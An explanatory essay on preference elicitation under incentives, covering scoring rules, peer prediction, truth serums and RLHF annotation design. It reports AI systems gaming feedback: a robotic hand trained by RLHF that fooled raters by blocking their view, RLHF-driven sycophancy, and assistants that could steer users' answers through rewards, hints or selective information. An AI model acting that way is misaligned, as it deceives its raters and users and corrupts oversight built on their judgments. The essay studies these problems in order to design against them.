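# Eliciting human values when the questioner controls the incentives for answers

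## How a questioner can affect the answers it receives

Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what someone values or believes, whether by asking them or by offering choices and seeing which they take. *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2007) describes surveys as the most common way to learn how much people value goods that aren't sold in a market, such as clean air. Companies that build AI models pay people to judge which of two replies is better, then train the models on those judgments. AI assistants ask their users how they would like to be helped.

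In each of these cases, the party that asks also has some influence over how each answer affects the person who gives it. That party, which may be a person, an organisation or an AI system, is called the questioner below, and the person who answers is called the respondent. The answer is called a report, a term economists use because what people say can differ from what they value or believe.

Suppose a user uploads the first chapter of a novel to a writing assistant. Before commenting, the assistant asks whether she wants blunt or flattering advice. The company behind the assistant scores it on how satisfied users say they are afterwards. Suppose also that flattered users give higher ratings.

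Suppose an assistant asks a user whether she wants blunt or flattering feedback, and she answers "flattering". She may value encouragement more than criticism at this stage. She may value criticism but believe that this assistant's blunt mode is merely rude and would teach her nothing. Or she may hold neither view and gain something by giving that answer. Her answer is the same in all three cases, but she values flattery only in the first. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes the general difficulty as an inversion problem, because one cannot simply work backwards from behaviour to preference. In its example, a smart pantry records that a user takes crisps whenever they are there and infers that he prefers them, when he would rather eat something healthier and is giving in to habit.

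Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent judges from data used to train AI models, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Respondents without a settled view are presumably the easiest for a questioner to influence.

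### Four ways to affect an answer

The most obvious method is to reward one answer. The assistant could offer a free month of service to users who pick flattering advice. The reward can also be less obvious. If "blunt" leads to five follow-up questions and "flattering" leads straight to the comments, a user in a hurry has a reason to say "flattering" whatever she thinks of flattery.

The assistant could also hint at a preferred answer without attaching any reward or penalty to it. For example, it could say, "Most writers find encouragement more useful at this point. Shall I keep it encouraging?" This is formally the same question as before, but many people will agree out of politeness or because they take the hint as advice. When respondents change their answers because of what they guess the questioner wants, researchers call the change a demand effect.

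A subtler method is to control what the user knows. Suppose the assistant shows her a sample of each style before she chooses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes such a pair, written for someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply is advice to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one offers sympathy, but it also includes a suggestion to pick the one or two points the audience should remember. Lambert uses the pair only to illustrate style, but a person might choose the warm sample for the extra suggestion, in which case a questioner who recorded a preference for warmth would be wrong.

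Selective information works even on a respondent who knows that someone has selected it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. Without further evidence, she acquits. A prosecutor gains from every conviction and can choose what kind of investigation to run, but must disclose the result. Suppose that he chooses one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Incriminating results then occur in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of the defendants in those cases are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts twice as many people as she believes to be guilty, although nobody has lied to her and she understands how the investigation works.

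Finally, a questioner can change what the user wants. After months of praise, the novelist may come to need it and sincerely answer "flattering" when the assistant asks again. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has been trained for her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the request.

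In the earlier cases, a user who valued blunt advice all along can say so once the questioner takes away the free month, drops the hint, or shows two samples of equal quality. In this last case, if her values have changed, she will give the new answer even when asked again under perfect conditions. Better survey technique cannot settle whether that answer should count, because that depends on which of her preferences has authority.

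### The respondent's choice and the questioner's payoff

A simple sum puts these possibilities in one frame. Take a user who in fact values blunt advice. Let *h* be what answering honestly is worth to her, and let *t* be whatever the questioner attaches to a given reply: money, praise, convenience. Her two options come to

- "blunt": *h* + *t*(blunt)
- "flattering": *t*(flattering)

The respondent answers honestly as long as the extra reward for saying "flattering" does not exceed the value she places on honesty. If honesty is worth $3 to her, a $2 credit for saying "flattering" won't change her answer, but a $5 credit will. A hint can act like a reward if she cares about the questioner's approval. Information and changed wants alter which reply is honest or how much giving it matters to her. A procedure is incentive-compatible when an honest report is the respondent's best choice, whatever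 she happens to value. For beliefs, the classic tool is a scoring rule, a formula that pays respondents based on the probability they state and what then happens.

Part of *h* comes from the consequences of the answer. If the user says "blunt", she gets the blunt advice she wants. Carson and Groves (2010) base their account of surveys on this point in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*. They call a question consequential when respondents believe that their answers may influence a decision they care about. If a question is inconsequential, any reply serves the respondent equally well, so standard economic theory gives no basis for predicting what people will say. But consequences do not guarantee honesty. When a survey asks whether people would give voluntarily to a public project, saying yes makes the project more likely without committing anyone to paying, so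 respondents have a reason to overstate. People do later give far less than such surveys predict.

The other part of *h* is a reluctance to lie, which is larger than economists long assumed. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants privately observed a random outcome, such as the roll of a die, and were paid according to the outcome they reported, so experimenters could not catch individual liars. People still gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even when the payoffs were 500 times larger. This is good evidence that *h* is well above zero for matters of fact, but it probably carries over only partly to questions about values. A die roll has one true answer, but a user who is half inclined to each kind of advice can give the rewarded reply without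 saying anything she would recognise as a lie.

Since *h* varies from person to person, a modest reward changes some answers and not others. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer blunt advice and 40 prefer flattery, but honesty is worth less than $2 to 30 of the 60. If the questioner attaches a $2 credit to the answer "flattering", 70 users will give it. The questioner cannot tell which of the 70 switched. The 30 who still say "blunt" are more credible, because they gave up money to say it.

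The questioner also has a payoff. *Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) analyses a model in which one party tries to get another to take some action. Giving an answer can be treated as such an action. The person who acts maximises her own payoff plus the payment *t*, as in the sum above. The party trying to influence her receives *v* − *kt*, where *v* is the value of her action to that party and *k* is the cost of giving her one unit of reward.

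A questioner is indifferent between answers when *v* is the same for all of them, though it may still care a lot about accuracy. For example, a pollster who loses clients over bad forecasts wants true reports but has no reason to prefer either candidate. A questioner has a stake when *v* is higher for one answer than for another, whether or not that answer is true. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has a stake in conviction, while their judge gains only from a correct verdict. The writing assistant also has a stake, because its score rises when users choose flattery.

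Together, the two payoffs show when the questioner's stake in an answer leads to a distorted one. To move the user who values honesty at $3, the questioner must attach a reward worth slightly more than $3 to "flattering", which costs it about 3*k* dollars. If her saying "flattering" is worth $5 to the questioner and *k* is 1, as with ordinary money, the questioner gains nearly $2 by buying the answer. With a stake of only $2, it would lose money. But software can supply praise and convenience using almost no resources, so *k* may be close to zero for an AI system, and then even a slight stake is enough to distort the answer.

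Luo's main result is that when one party holds private information and deals with another repeatedly, the informed party always has a best plan in which it pays the other only after committing to reveal everything it knows from then on. Until then, it does at least as well by rationing information as by paying. The result assumes that the informed party can commit to a plan in advance, which many questioners cannot do. Still, it suggests that the absence of visible payments is weak evidence that nobody is steering the answers.

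### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, rate highly. It became widely known when ChatGPT was released in 2022. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Whether advice should be blunt or flattering can't be checked in the same way, and a model's tone comes largely from RLHF.

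The process begins when a model that can already follow instructions writes two or more replies to the same prompt, such as a blunt and a flattering comment on the novelist's chapter. The company training the model is already the questioner at this stage, before it has asked anyone anything, because it determines the alternatives by choosing the prompts and the model.

In human comparisons, an annotator, a person paid to judge a model's outputs, reads the replies and marks the better one. The company, usually through a data vendor, recruits, instructs and pays the annotators. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that pay is often per example, which rewards haste, and that OpenAI has described selecting annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. The interface can also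 affect the answers. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so an annotator who thought two replies equally good had to favor one, and the training data kept only which reply was favored, not how strongly. Companies also collect feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from users of the finished product. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that when these users are anonymous, companies cannot rely on contracts or on test questions with known answers.

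Respondents can have a stake in how their answers are used. For example, an annotator who understands how the company combines judgments may misreport hers to pull the model towards her own views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this possibility as a reason to design the collection of feedback as carefully as a voting rule.

The third step replaces the annotators with a reward model, a model trained on their judgments to predict how highly people would rate an output. It gives each reply a score *r*. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

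P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The company then uses the reward model, instead of people, to judge replies that no annotator saw. The reward model is fitted only to what annotators reported, so if they picked the flattering comment because it was quicker to read, the model will score flattering comments as better.

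In the last step, training, the model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The algorithm usually also penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it started. Companies often run the cycle several times, so in later rounds the annotators compare outputs that earlier approval has shaped. Once the product is released, the trained model may also put questions to users directly, as the writing assistant does.

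At this point the trained model is, in a limited sense, a questioner with a stake in the answers. Training strengthens whatever earned approval, including outputs that earned it by swaying the person who judged them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. It has intent only if something like reasoning or planning about the effect lies behind the behaviour. A system can fail to exploit an incentive, for instance when training is too short for it to find the rewarded behaviour, and it can act on an incentive without intent.

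The clearest case is an experiment, recounted by Casper and colleagues, in which researchers used RLHF to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The annotators watched two-dimensional images of the hand, and it learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping. The researchers did not want false verdicts, and nothing in the account suggests that the hand had any representation of the annotators. It learned to control what they could see because they approved of the movements that did so. In the same way, this kind of training can make a language model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to endorse what a person believes or wants to hear even when that is wrong.

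## Payments that make honest answers the best answers

Economists and statisticians have spent decades designing payment schemes for questioners who want the truth rather than a particular answer. Each scheme ties the payment to the answer so that respondents can expect to receive less if they misreport.

### Prices and probabilities

If a respondent values a mug at $6 and the questioner will charge her whatever she says she would pay, she gains nothing by saying $6, so she names a lower figure. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak removed this problem in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) by separating the bid from the price. The respondent states the most she would pay, and the questioner then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the mug at that price, and otherwise she keeps her money.

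Suppose the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10. With an honest bid of $6, she buys 60% of the time at an average price of $3, for an expected gain of 0.6 × $3 = $1.80. With a bid of $8, she buys 80% of the time at an average price of $4, for an expected gain of 0.8 × $2 = $1.60. The higher bid only adds purchases at prices between $6 and $8, and she loses money on all of them. A bid of $4 also yields $1.60, because she misses purchases she would have wanted at prices between $4 and $6. In general, a bid of *b* dollars gives an expected gain of (6*b* − *b*²/2)/10, which peaks at *b* = 6. Her bid determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she has no reason to bid below her true value.

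A scoring rule does for beliefs what the random price does for valuations. Suppose the questioner asks how likely rain is tomorrow, and the respondent states a probability *q*. The quadratic scoring rule pays her

- 1 − (1 − *q*)² dollars if it rains
- 1 − *q*² dollars if it stays dry

If she actually believes that the probability is *p*, her expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

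Only the last term depends on what she says. It is the squared distance between her report *q* and her belief *p*, and it lowers her expected payment unless *q* = *p*. If she believes 0.7, she expects 79 cents from saying so and 70 cents from claiming that rain is certain. The squaring is essential because if the rule paid *q* for rain and 1 − *q* for dry weather, she would expect 58 cents from honesty and 70 cents from claiming certainty.

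The derivation assumes she cares only about her average payment. Someone who dislikes risk may say 0.5, which pays 75 cents whatever the weather, instead of an honest 0.7, which pays either 91 or 51 cents. Experimenters therefore often use a binarized scoring rule, in which the score is her chance of winning a fixed prize. She either wins or doesn't, so she does best to maximise that chance, however she feels about risk.

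### How people respond in the laboratory

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They asked participants for probabilities that the instructions had already supplied, so the researchers could recognise a false report. When participants had full information about the payoffs, more than 40% of reports were false, and the errors tended towards 50%. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the payoff numbers and told them only that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning.

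The random-price procedure has also worked poorly in practice. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave participants a card they could redeem for $2 and asked for the lowest price they would accept for it. The best answer was $2, but most participants named another price, many apparently because they believed they would receive whatever price they named.

One reason may be that mistakes cost respondents little. Bidding $2 too much for the mug costs 20 cents on average, and misstating a probability by ten points costs one cent under a rule that pays up to a dollar. Incentives this weak do little to correct a confused respondent, and a complicated payoff table may itself confuse her. Much of the honesty in such experiments probably comes from the reluctance to lie that Abeler and colleagues measured, and from trust in an experimenter who says that honesty pays.

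### Answers that nobody can check

Scoring rules need an observed outcome to score answers against. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies a related idea to workers whose judgments train the language models behind navigation apps. Workers report, for example, whether a road is congested. The platform later checks their reports against road sensors and gives accurate workers more weight in the next round. Hao and Duan prove that workers who want influence then do best by reporting honestly. This check isn't available for questions about values, such as whether a novelist really values blunt advice, because no sensor can establish the answer.

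When there is no outcome to check an answer against, payment usually depends on somebody else's answer. Suppose a company asks two annotators whether they like a reply and pays them both if they agree. This can reward lying. Suppose both like 68% of replies, both dislike 8%, and each is alone in disliking another 12%. Each annotator then dislikes 20% of replies, and her colleague likes 60% of those. So when she dislikes a reply, she is more likely to be paid if she says she likes it, assuming her colleague answers honestly.

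Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) correct for this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with a method called peer prediction. The questioner, who knows these percentages, converts each annotator's answer into a forecast of what her colleague will say. "Dislike" becomes a 60% forecast that the colleague says "like", and "like" becomes an 85% forecast (68 out of 80). The questioner then pays for the forecast with the quadratic rule, treating the colleague's answer as the outcome. An annotator who dislikes the reply believes the chance is 60%, so she wants the questioner to use that forecast. She expects 76 cents if she answers honestly and 70 cents if she lies. An annotator who likes the reply expects 87 cents if she answers honestly and 81 cents if she lies.

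This works only if her colleague is also honest. If both say "like" to everything, each receives 98 cents per reply, compared with an average of 85 cents when both are honest, and neither can earn more by changing strategy alone. The method also requires the questioner to know how often opinions match, and the annotators to reason from the same figures.

Later methods make this coordination less attractive. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) proposes paying for agreement, but dividing the payment by the square root of how often people agree on that answer across similar items, so agreement on a rare answer earns more. With a base payment of $1, an annotator who dislikes a reply expects $1.41 from saying so and 73 cents from hiding it. Honest annotators average about $1.11 per reply, while annotators who always say "like" receive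 $1.

All these calculations require data about how respondents' opinions are distributed. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, avoids this requirement by asking each respondent for her own answer and for the share of other people she expects to give each answer. Suppose 40% of writers say they prefer blunt advice to flattering advice, and every writer predicted 30%. Because "blunt" is more common than predicted, everyone who chose it receives the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.30, or about 0.29 points. Those who chose "flattering", which is less common than predicted, receive the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.70, or about −0.15 points. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

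Honest answers score better on average because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose the writers know that the share who prefer blunt advice is either 60% or 20%, and think the two equally likely. A writer who prefers blunt advice has reason to think 60% more likely, and on average she expects a share of 50%. One who prefers flattery expects 33%. The first writer therefore thinks the group will underestimate how popular blunt advice is, and "blunt" scores well when that happens. On average, she expects 0.11 points from answering "blunt" and −0.19 from answering "flattering". A writer who prefers flattery expects 0.05 from answering "flattering" and −0.28 from answering "blunt".

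The argument assumes many respondents who start from the same beliefs, reason correctly about probability and expect each other to be honest. If they all say "flattering" and predict that everyone will, they all score zero, so they earn less than they would by answering honestly. But if they all swapped the two labels, they would score exactly as well as by telling the truth. The incentive disappears when the split is common knowledge. If everyone knows that exactly 30% prefer blunt advice, neither answer can be surprisingly common, so both score zero.

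### Agreement between rankings

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, connects peer prediction and the truth serum to the annotators whose judgments train AI models. These annotators mostly compare replies, and comparisons are easier to reward than ratings. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* in which each annotator ranks the same set of replies. For every pair of replies, she gains a point if another annotator put the two in the same order and loses a point if not. If she ranks three replies A, B, C and the other annotator ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so she scores 1.

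Paying for simple agreement failed for "like" and "dislike" because one answer was much more common, so an annotator with the rare opinion expected to be in the minority. With two replies, an annotator who hasn't read them has no reason to expect her peers to prefer either one. If she reads both and finds A better, she has reason to think her peers will too. Chen and colleagues formalize this as a condition that several standard models of ranking satisfy. In these models, each reply is equally likely at first to be the better one, and each annotator sees a noisy version of a shared true order. She is more likely to see two replies in the right order than reversed.

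The proof that honesty is best works like a sorting algorithm. It starts with any false ranking and swaps two neighbouring replies that the annotator has placed in the opposite order to her own judgment. The swap changes only that comparison, to the order her peers are more likely to share. Each swap raises her average score without lowering her chance of reaching any particular score, and repeated swaps eventually produce her honest ranking. Honesty is therefore also the best choice for someone who dislikes risk or needs a minimum score to be rehired. Traditional peer-prediction methods guarantee honesty only for people who care about their average score.

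Annotators could still coordinate by ranking replies in the order they appear on the screen. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the replies for each annotator. They prove that, once annotators have no common labels to coordinate on, honesty pays more than any other set of strategies except the one in which everyone reverses their ranking. But annotators who all rank longer replies higher will still agree after shuffling, and length is much quicker to judge than quality.

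The assumption of a shared true order is also more plausible for some questions than for others. Annotators who rank summaries by accuracy are presumably all judging the same thing. But an annotator who prefers blunt comments, and knows that most of her colleagues do not, will expect to earn more by reporting the ranking she expects from them than by reporting her own. In tests on simulated rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences, the mechanism's payments tracked the quality of reports more closely than rival methods' payments did. But no one was paid for their rankings in these tests, so the results cannot show whether real annotators would respond to the incentive.

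### When answers determine the next question

An AI assistant usually chooses its next question based on the last answer. This saves time, but it gives respondents a new reason to lie. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) describes an experimenter, Alice, who wants to know how likely Bob thinks some event is.

Suppose Bob believes that rain is 70% likely. In each of two rounds, he has one token to spend on tickets that pay $1 if it rains or tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. Alice will pay out one of the rounds, chosen at random. In round one, every ticket costs one token. If Bob buys the rain ticket, Alice concludes that he considers rain more likely than not. To find out how much more likely, she raises the price of rain tickets, and his next token buys three-quarters of one. If he buys the dry ticket, she lowers the price of rain tickets, and his next token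 buys one and a half. Honest choices in both rounds earn him about 61 cents on average. If he pretends to expect dry weather in round one, he earns about 68 cents on average, because he can then buy rain tickets at the lower price.

The same thing happens in a common test of attitudes to risk. Alice offers Bob a choice between a coin flip for $1 and a small sure payment, then raises the sure payment until he takes it. Bob has a reason to keep refusing even after he would prefer the sure payment, because refusing brings better offers. Echenique and Prasad show that, under fairly mild assumptions, people with different attitudes to risk still accept at different amounts. Alice can therefore infer Bob's attitude from the inflated amount, but she needs an accurate model of how he is gaming her.

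A cleaner remedy is to let Bob's answers affect his payment only through the final valuation they lead to. Alice can then halve the range of possible valuations with each question and find his to the nearest cent in about seven questions, compared with up to a hundred if she raises the offer a cent at a time. She could, for instance, treat the final figure as his bid in the random-price procedure, so that he would want it to be right. If she simply carried out his last choice instead, he could keep refusing sure money until she offered nearly a dollar, then accept.

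Echenique and Prasad find that a procedure that makes honest answers the best answers for a wide class of preferences may need a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of things to be learned. But for beliefs about a list of possible events, they give such a procedure that is almost as fast as ones that ignore incentives.

### Annotators who save effort

Payments have to make it worthwhile for annotators to read the replies and form a judgment, as well as to report it honestly. In the peer-prediction example, an annotator who reads each reply and reports honestly earns 85 cents on average. If her colleague is honest, she can earn almost 84 cents by saying "like" every time without reading. Reading earns her only about a cent more, so she will do it only if she values the effort at less than that. To raise the gain to a dollar, the company would have to multiply the stakes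 by 80.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model this problem with annotators who choose both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. The model uses the same assumptions about pairwise choice as reward models do. They define three properties a payment scheme should have. Roughly, it should keep annotators from settling into a pattern of uninformed answers, make honesty the best response to honest colleagues, and make effort competitive with idleness. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three, so their work so far mainly describes what a solution would need.

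Companies can hardly run such schemes on the anonymous users of a finished product. *Users as Annotators* instead proposes estimating how attentive each user is. The company shows each user one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. A user with attentiveness *η* picks the stronger model's reply with probability ½ + *η*(*μ* − ½), where *μ* is how often a careful judge would pick it. If *μ* is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model's reply 60% of the time, her attentiveness is one-half. The company can then discard ratings from users whose attentiveness falls below a threshold.

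The company needs a separate estimate of *μ*, because a perfectly careful user with *μ* = 0.6 makes the same choices as a mostly careless one with *μ* = 1. Sincere disagreement can also look like carelessness, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to learn about values. A user who prefers the weaker model's warmer tone will seem inattentive, and the filter will remove her.

### Annotators who try to steer the model

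Other annotators care how the finished model behaves. In the common form of RLHF, the company pools all judgments without tracking who made them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that an annotator in this system always gains by overstating her preferences.

Their proof relies on the fact that pooled training produces a model with the same effect on people's welfare as a procedure that answers each request by picking an annotator at random and copying her choice. Suppose ten annotators each judge a tenth of the comparisons, and one of them mildly prefers blunt replies. If blunt replies lead by one point in her Bradley–Terry scores, she picks them 73% of the time. If she acts as though her preference were three times as strong, she picks them 95% of the time, and the model's share of blunt replies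 rises by about two percentage points. Exaggerating a little more always helps her, so no level of exaggeration is best.

The proof assumes that annotators choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, that a fixed list of features captures what they care about, and that the mix of requests is the same in use as in training. Its definition of overstatement includes some fairly innocent behavior. An "honest" annotator with a weak preference would sometimes pick the reply she likes less, so an annotator who consistently picks the one she likes better counts as exaggerating.

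If everyone is perfectly consistent, pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. Each comparison then acts as a vote, and people who vote against their own preference can only push the model away from what they want. But votes don't show how strongly people feel. A few people who would be badly hurt by blunt comments count no more than the same number who slightly prefer them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a system can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible welfare. The loss was limited in the four datasets they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model replies.

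Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find a similar trade-off. They show that under one existing training method, a single strategic annotator can make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by feigning a strong opinion about a feature that nobody, herself included, cares about. They also prove that with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method can produce a model *k* times worse than the best possible one, so ten annotators might get a tenth of the achievable benefit.

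The proof models training as an election. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. If training follows one annotator, the other nine may want the opposite, and if it considers only two options, both may be nearly worthless to everyone. These are worst cases, and ordinary training may be far from them.

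Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate honesty. Their method estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. Suppose five annotators put weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on bluntness. Both the mean and the median are 1. If the annotator with a weight of 3 claims 30, the mean rises to 6.4, but the median stays at 1. The remaining gain from lying shrinks as each annotator judges more comparisons, and the model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. These guarantees require that the model can vary each feature independently, for example by becoming blunter without becoming less encouraging. Real writing may not permit this.

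Payments can also discourage exaggeration. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) finds that when training maximises the total benefit to several groups, a group will usually gain by misreporting unless it has to pay. The standard remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss that her report imposes on everyone else. Suppose a blunt model is worth $5 to Ann, while a flattering one is worth $3 to Bea and $1 to Cy. The blunt model wins by $5 to $4, and Ann pays the $4 that the others lose. She would pay the same if she claimed $50. If Bea claimed $10, the flattering model would win, but she would pay Ann's $5 loss minus Cy's $1 gain, which is $4 for a model worth only $3 to her.

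*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes imposing costs on annotators, perhaps through taxes or negative payments, to make honesty their best choice. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) show that VCG charges can work even when participants only make pairwise choices. Their example is a grid operator that asks households which changes to their electricity use they would prefer. A household can still gain a little by lying because the operator has to estimate costs from these choices. Quadrupling the number of questions roughly halves the maximum gain.

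Such charges suit an electricity market better than annotation work, where a company would struggle to recruit people who might owe money for their opinions. All of these remedies also assume that annotators have settled preferences to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute.

### Commitment to the rule

All of these procedures depend on the questioner sticking to the announced rule after seeing the answers. Suppose the seller of the mug sets the price after hearing the bid. If the respondent bids $6, her true value, the seller charges $5.99 and she gains one cent. If she expects this, she bids less, and her bid no longer reveals what the mug is worth to her. For the procedure to work, the price must not depend on the bid, though it need not be uniform or even reasonable.

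Other methods have the same weakness. A scoring rule fails if the questioner can decide afterwards what counts as rain, and peer prediction fails if the questioner can choose a convenient peer after reading the answers. In the strategyproof form of RLHF that copies a randomly chosen annotator, the company must fix each annotator's weight before the reports arrive. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that annotators don't need to know these weights. Honesty remains their best choice as long as the weights don't depend on their reports.

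The procedures also assume that the questioner does not care which answer respondents give. A questioner who prefers one answer has a reason to break the payment rule or add to it. Adding even a small bonus for one answer to a quadratic scoring rule means that the truthful report no longer has the highest expected payment. The questioner can also follow the rule exactly and still influence the result by choosing the respondents. In pooled RLHF, for example, whoever chooses which annotators to hire also decides whose preferences count.

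Economic experiments meet these conditions reasonably well, largely by convention. As Echenique and Prasad explain, economists prohibit deception, pay subjects based on their choices and expect them to know as much as possible about the design. A person who rates a chatbot's reply has none of these assurances. She usually cannot see what the company will do with her rating, so even a well-designed rule would give her little reason to be honest unless she trusted the company to apply it. In experiments by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, participants were most truthful when they had only the experimenters' word that honesty paid. A company that profits from a particular answer can give its users the same assurance even if it is false.

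## Rewards for giving a particular answer

A software company asks a tester how likely its new app is to pass a security audit, and plans to show her answer to investors. It pays her by the quadratic scoring rule, under which she does best on average by stating her true belief *p*. But the company also wants a high number, so it adds a bonus of *b* dollars times the probability *r* that she reports. Her expected payment is

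1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)² + *br*

As she raises *r*, the bonus grows at a rate of *b* and her accuracy payment shrinks at a rate of 2(*r* − *p*). Her best report is where the two rates are equal:

2(*r* − *p*) = *b*, so *r* = *p* + *b*/2

If she believes 60% and *b* is 0.2, she says 70%. This costs her one cent in accuracy and earns her two cents in bonus, so she gains only one cent by lying. Even a slight reluctance to lie could outweigh that.

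The shift depends on how large the bonus is relative to the accuracy payment. If the company multiplies the quadratic payment by 10 and leaves the bonus unchanged, her best report is 61%. If it pays nothing for accuracy, any bonus makes 100% the best-paid answer. Answers to questions about values usually earn no accuracy payment, because no later event can settle them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that many authors would call a rule "proper", the usual term for one that rewards honesty, even if it paid zero for every report. Under such a rule, an honest answer earns the same as any other, so even a tiny bonus for a different answer makes that answer pay more.

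A respondent can face a bonus for giving a particular answer even if no one announces it. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) analyzes a contest whose rules happen to give one outcome more weight in a forecaster's expected score. If she believes this outcome is 80% likely, her best report is about 84%. She doesn't need to calculate that figure to benefit, because she gains by reporting a probability slightly higher than the one she believes.

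### Correcting for a known bonus

An investor who knows that *b* is 0.2 can recover the tester's belief by subtracting ten percentage points from her answer, as long as she reports less than 100%. Testers who believe 90% or more all report 100%, the highest possible answer, so the investor learns only that their beliefs are somewhere in that range. With a bonus of $2, every tester reports 100% and the investor learns nothing about their beliefs.

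The subtraction also assumes that she responds to the bonus as the algebra predicts. If she ignores it and honestly says 60%, the investor will wrongly conclude that she believes 50%.

If the investor doesn't know the bonus, he cannot correct for it. An answer of 70% could come from a tester who believes 70% and receives no bonus, or from one who believes 50% and has a *b* of 0.4. The company can make this worse by tailoring the bonus to each tester's belief. Suppose it offers 0.4 to testers who believe 50%, 0.2 to those who believe 60% and nothing to those who believe 70%. They all answer 70%, so the investor can't tell from their answers who believes what. He could still work out their average belief if he knew the average bonus, but a company trying to impress him has little reason to publish that bonus.

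To tailor bonuses in this way, the company has to guess what each person believes before she answers. This is hard for a pollster who telephones strangers, but probably easier for an AI company that has months of her conversations with its assistant.

### Paying a supervisor to hide evidence

Sometimes the person reporting works for one party and receives payments from another. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind an influential 1986 article, gives the example of a production engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output and tells the factory owner how many pieces are faulty. If the owner can observe every payment, he can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which gives her no reason to lie. He then bases the worker's pay on what she finds.

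This fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Both then gain when she understates the faults, because they can share the extra pay. In this example, she can forge her findings and the owner has no other evidence of quality, so her reports become worthless to him and he would do better not to hire her.

In the 1986 model, the supervisor has less freedom, because she can conceal evidence but not invent it. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, apply the same idea to an agency that regulates a monopoly for Congress. The agency's search for proof of the firm's true costs sometimes fails, so an agency that finds proof can either present it or claim to have found none. A firm with low costs wants the agency to hide the proof, because Congress will then pay the firm more than it needs.

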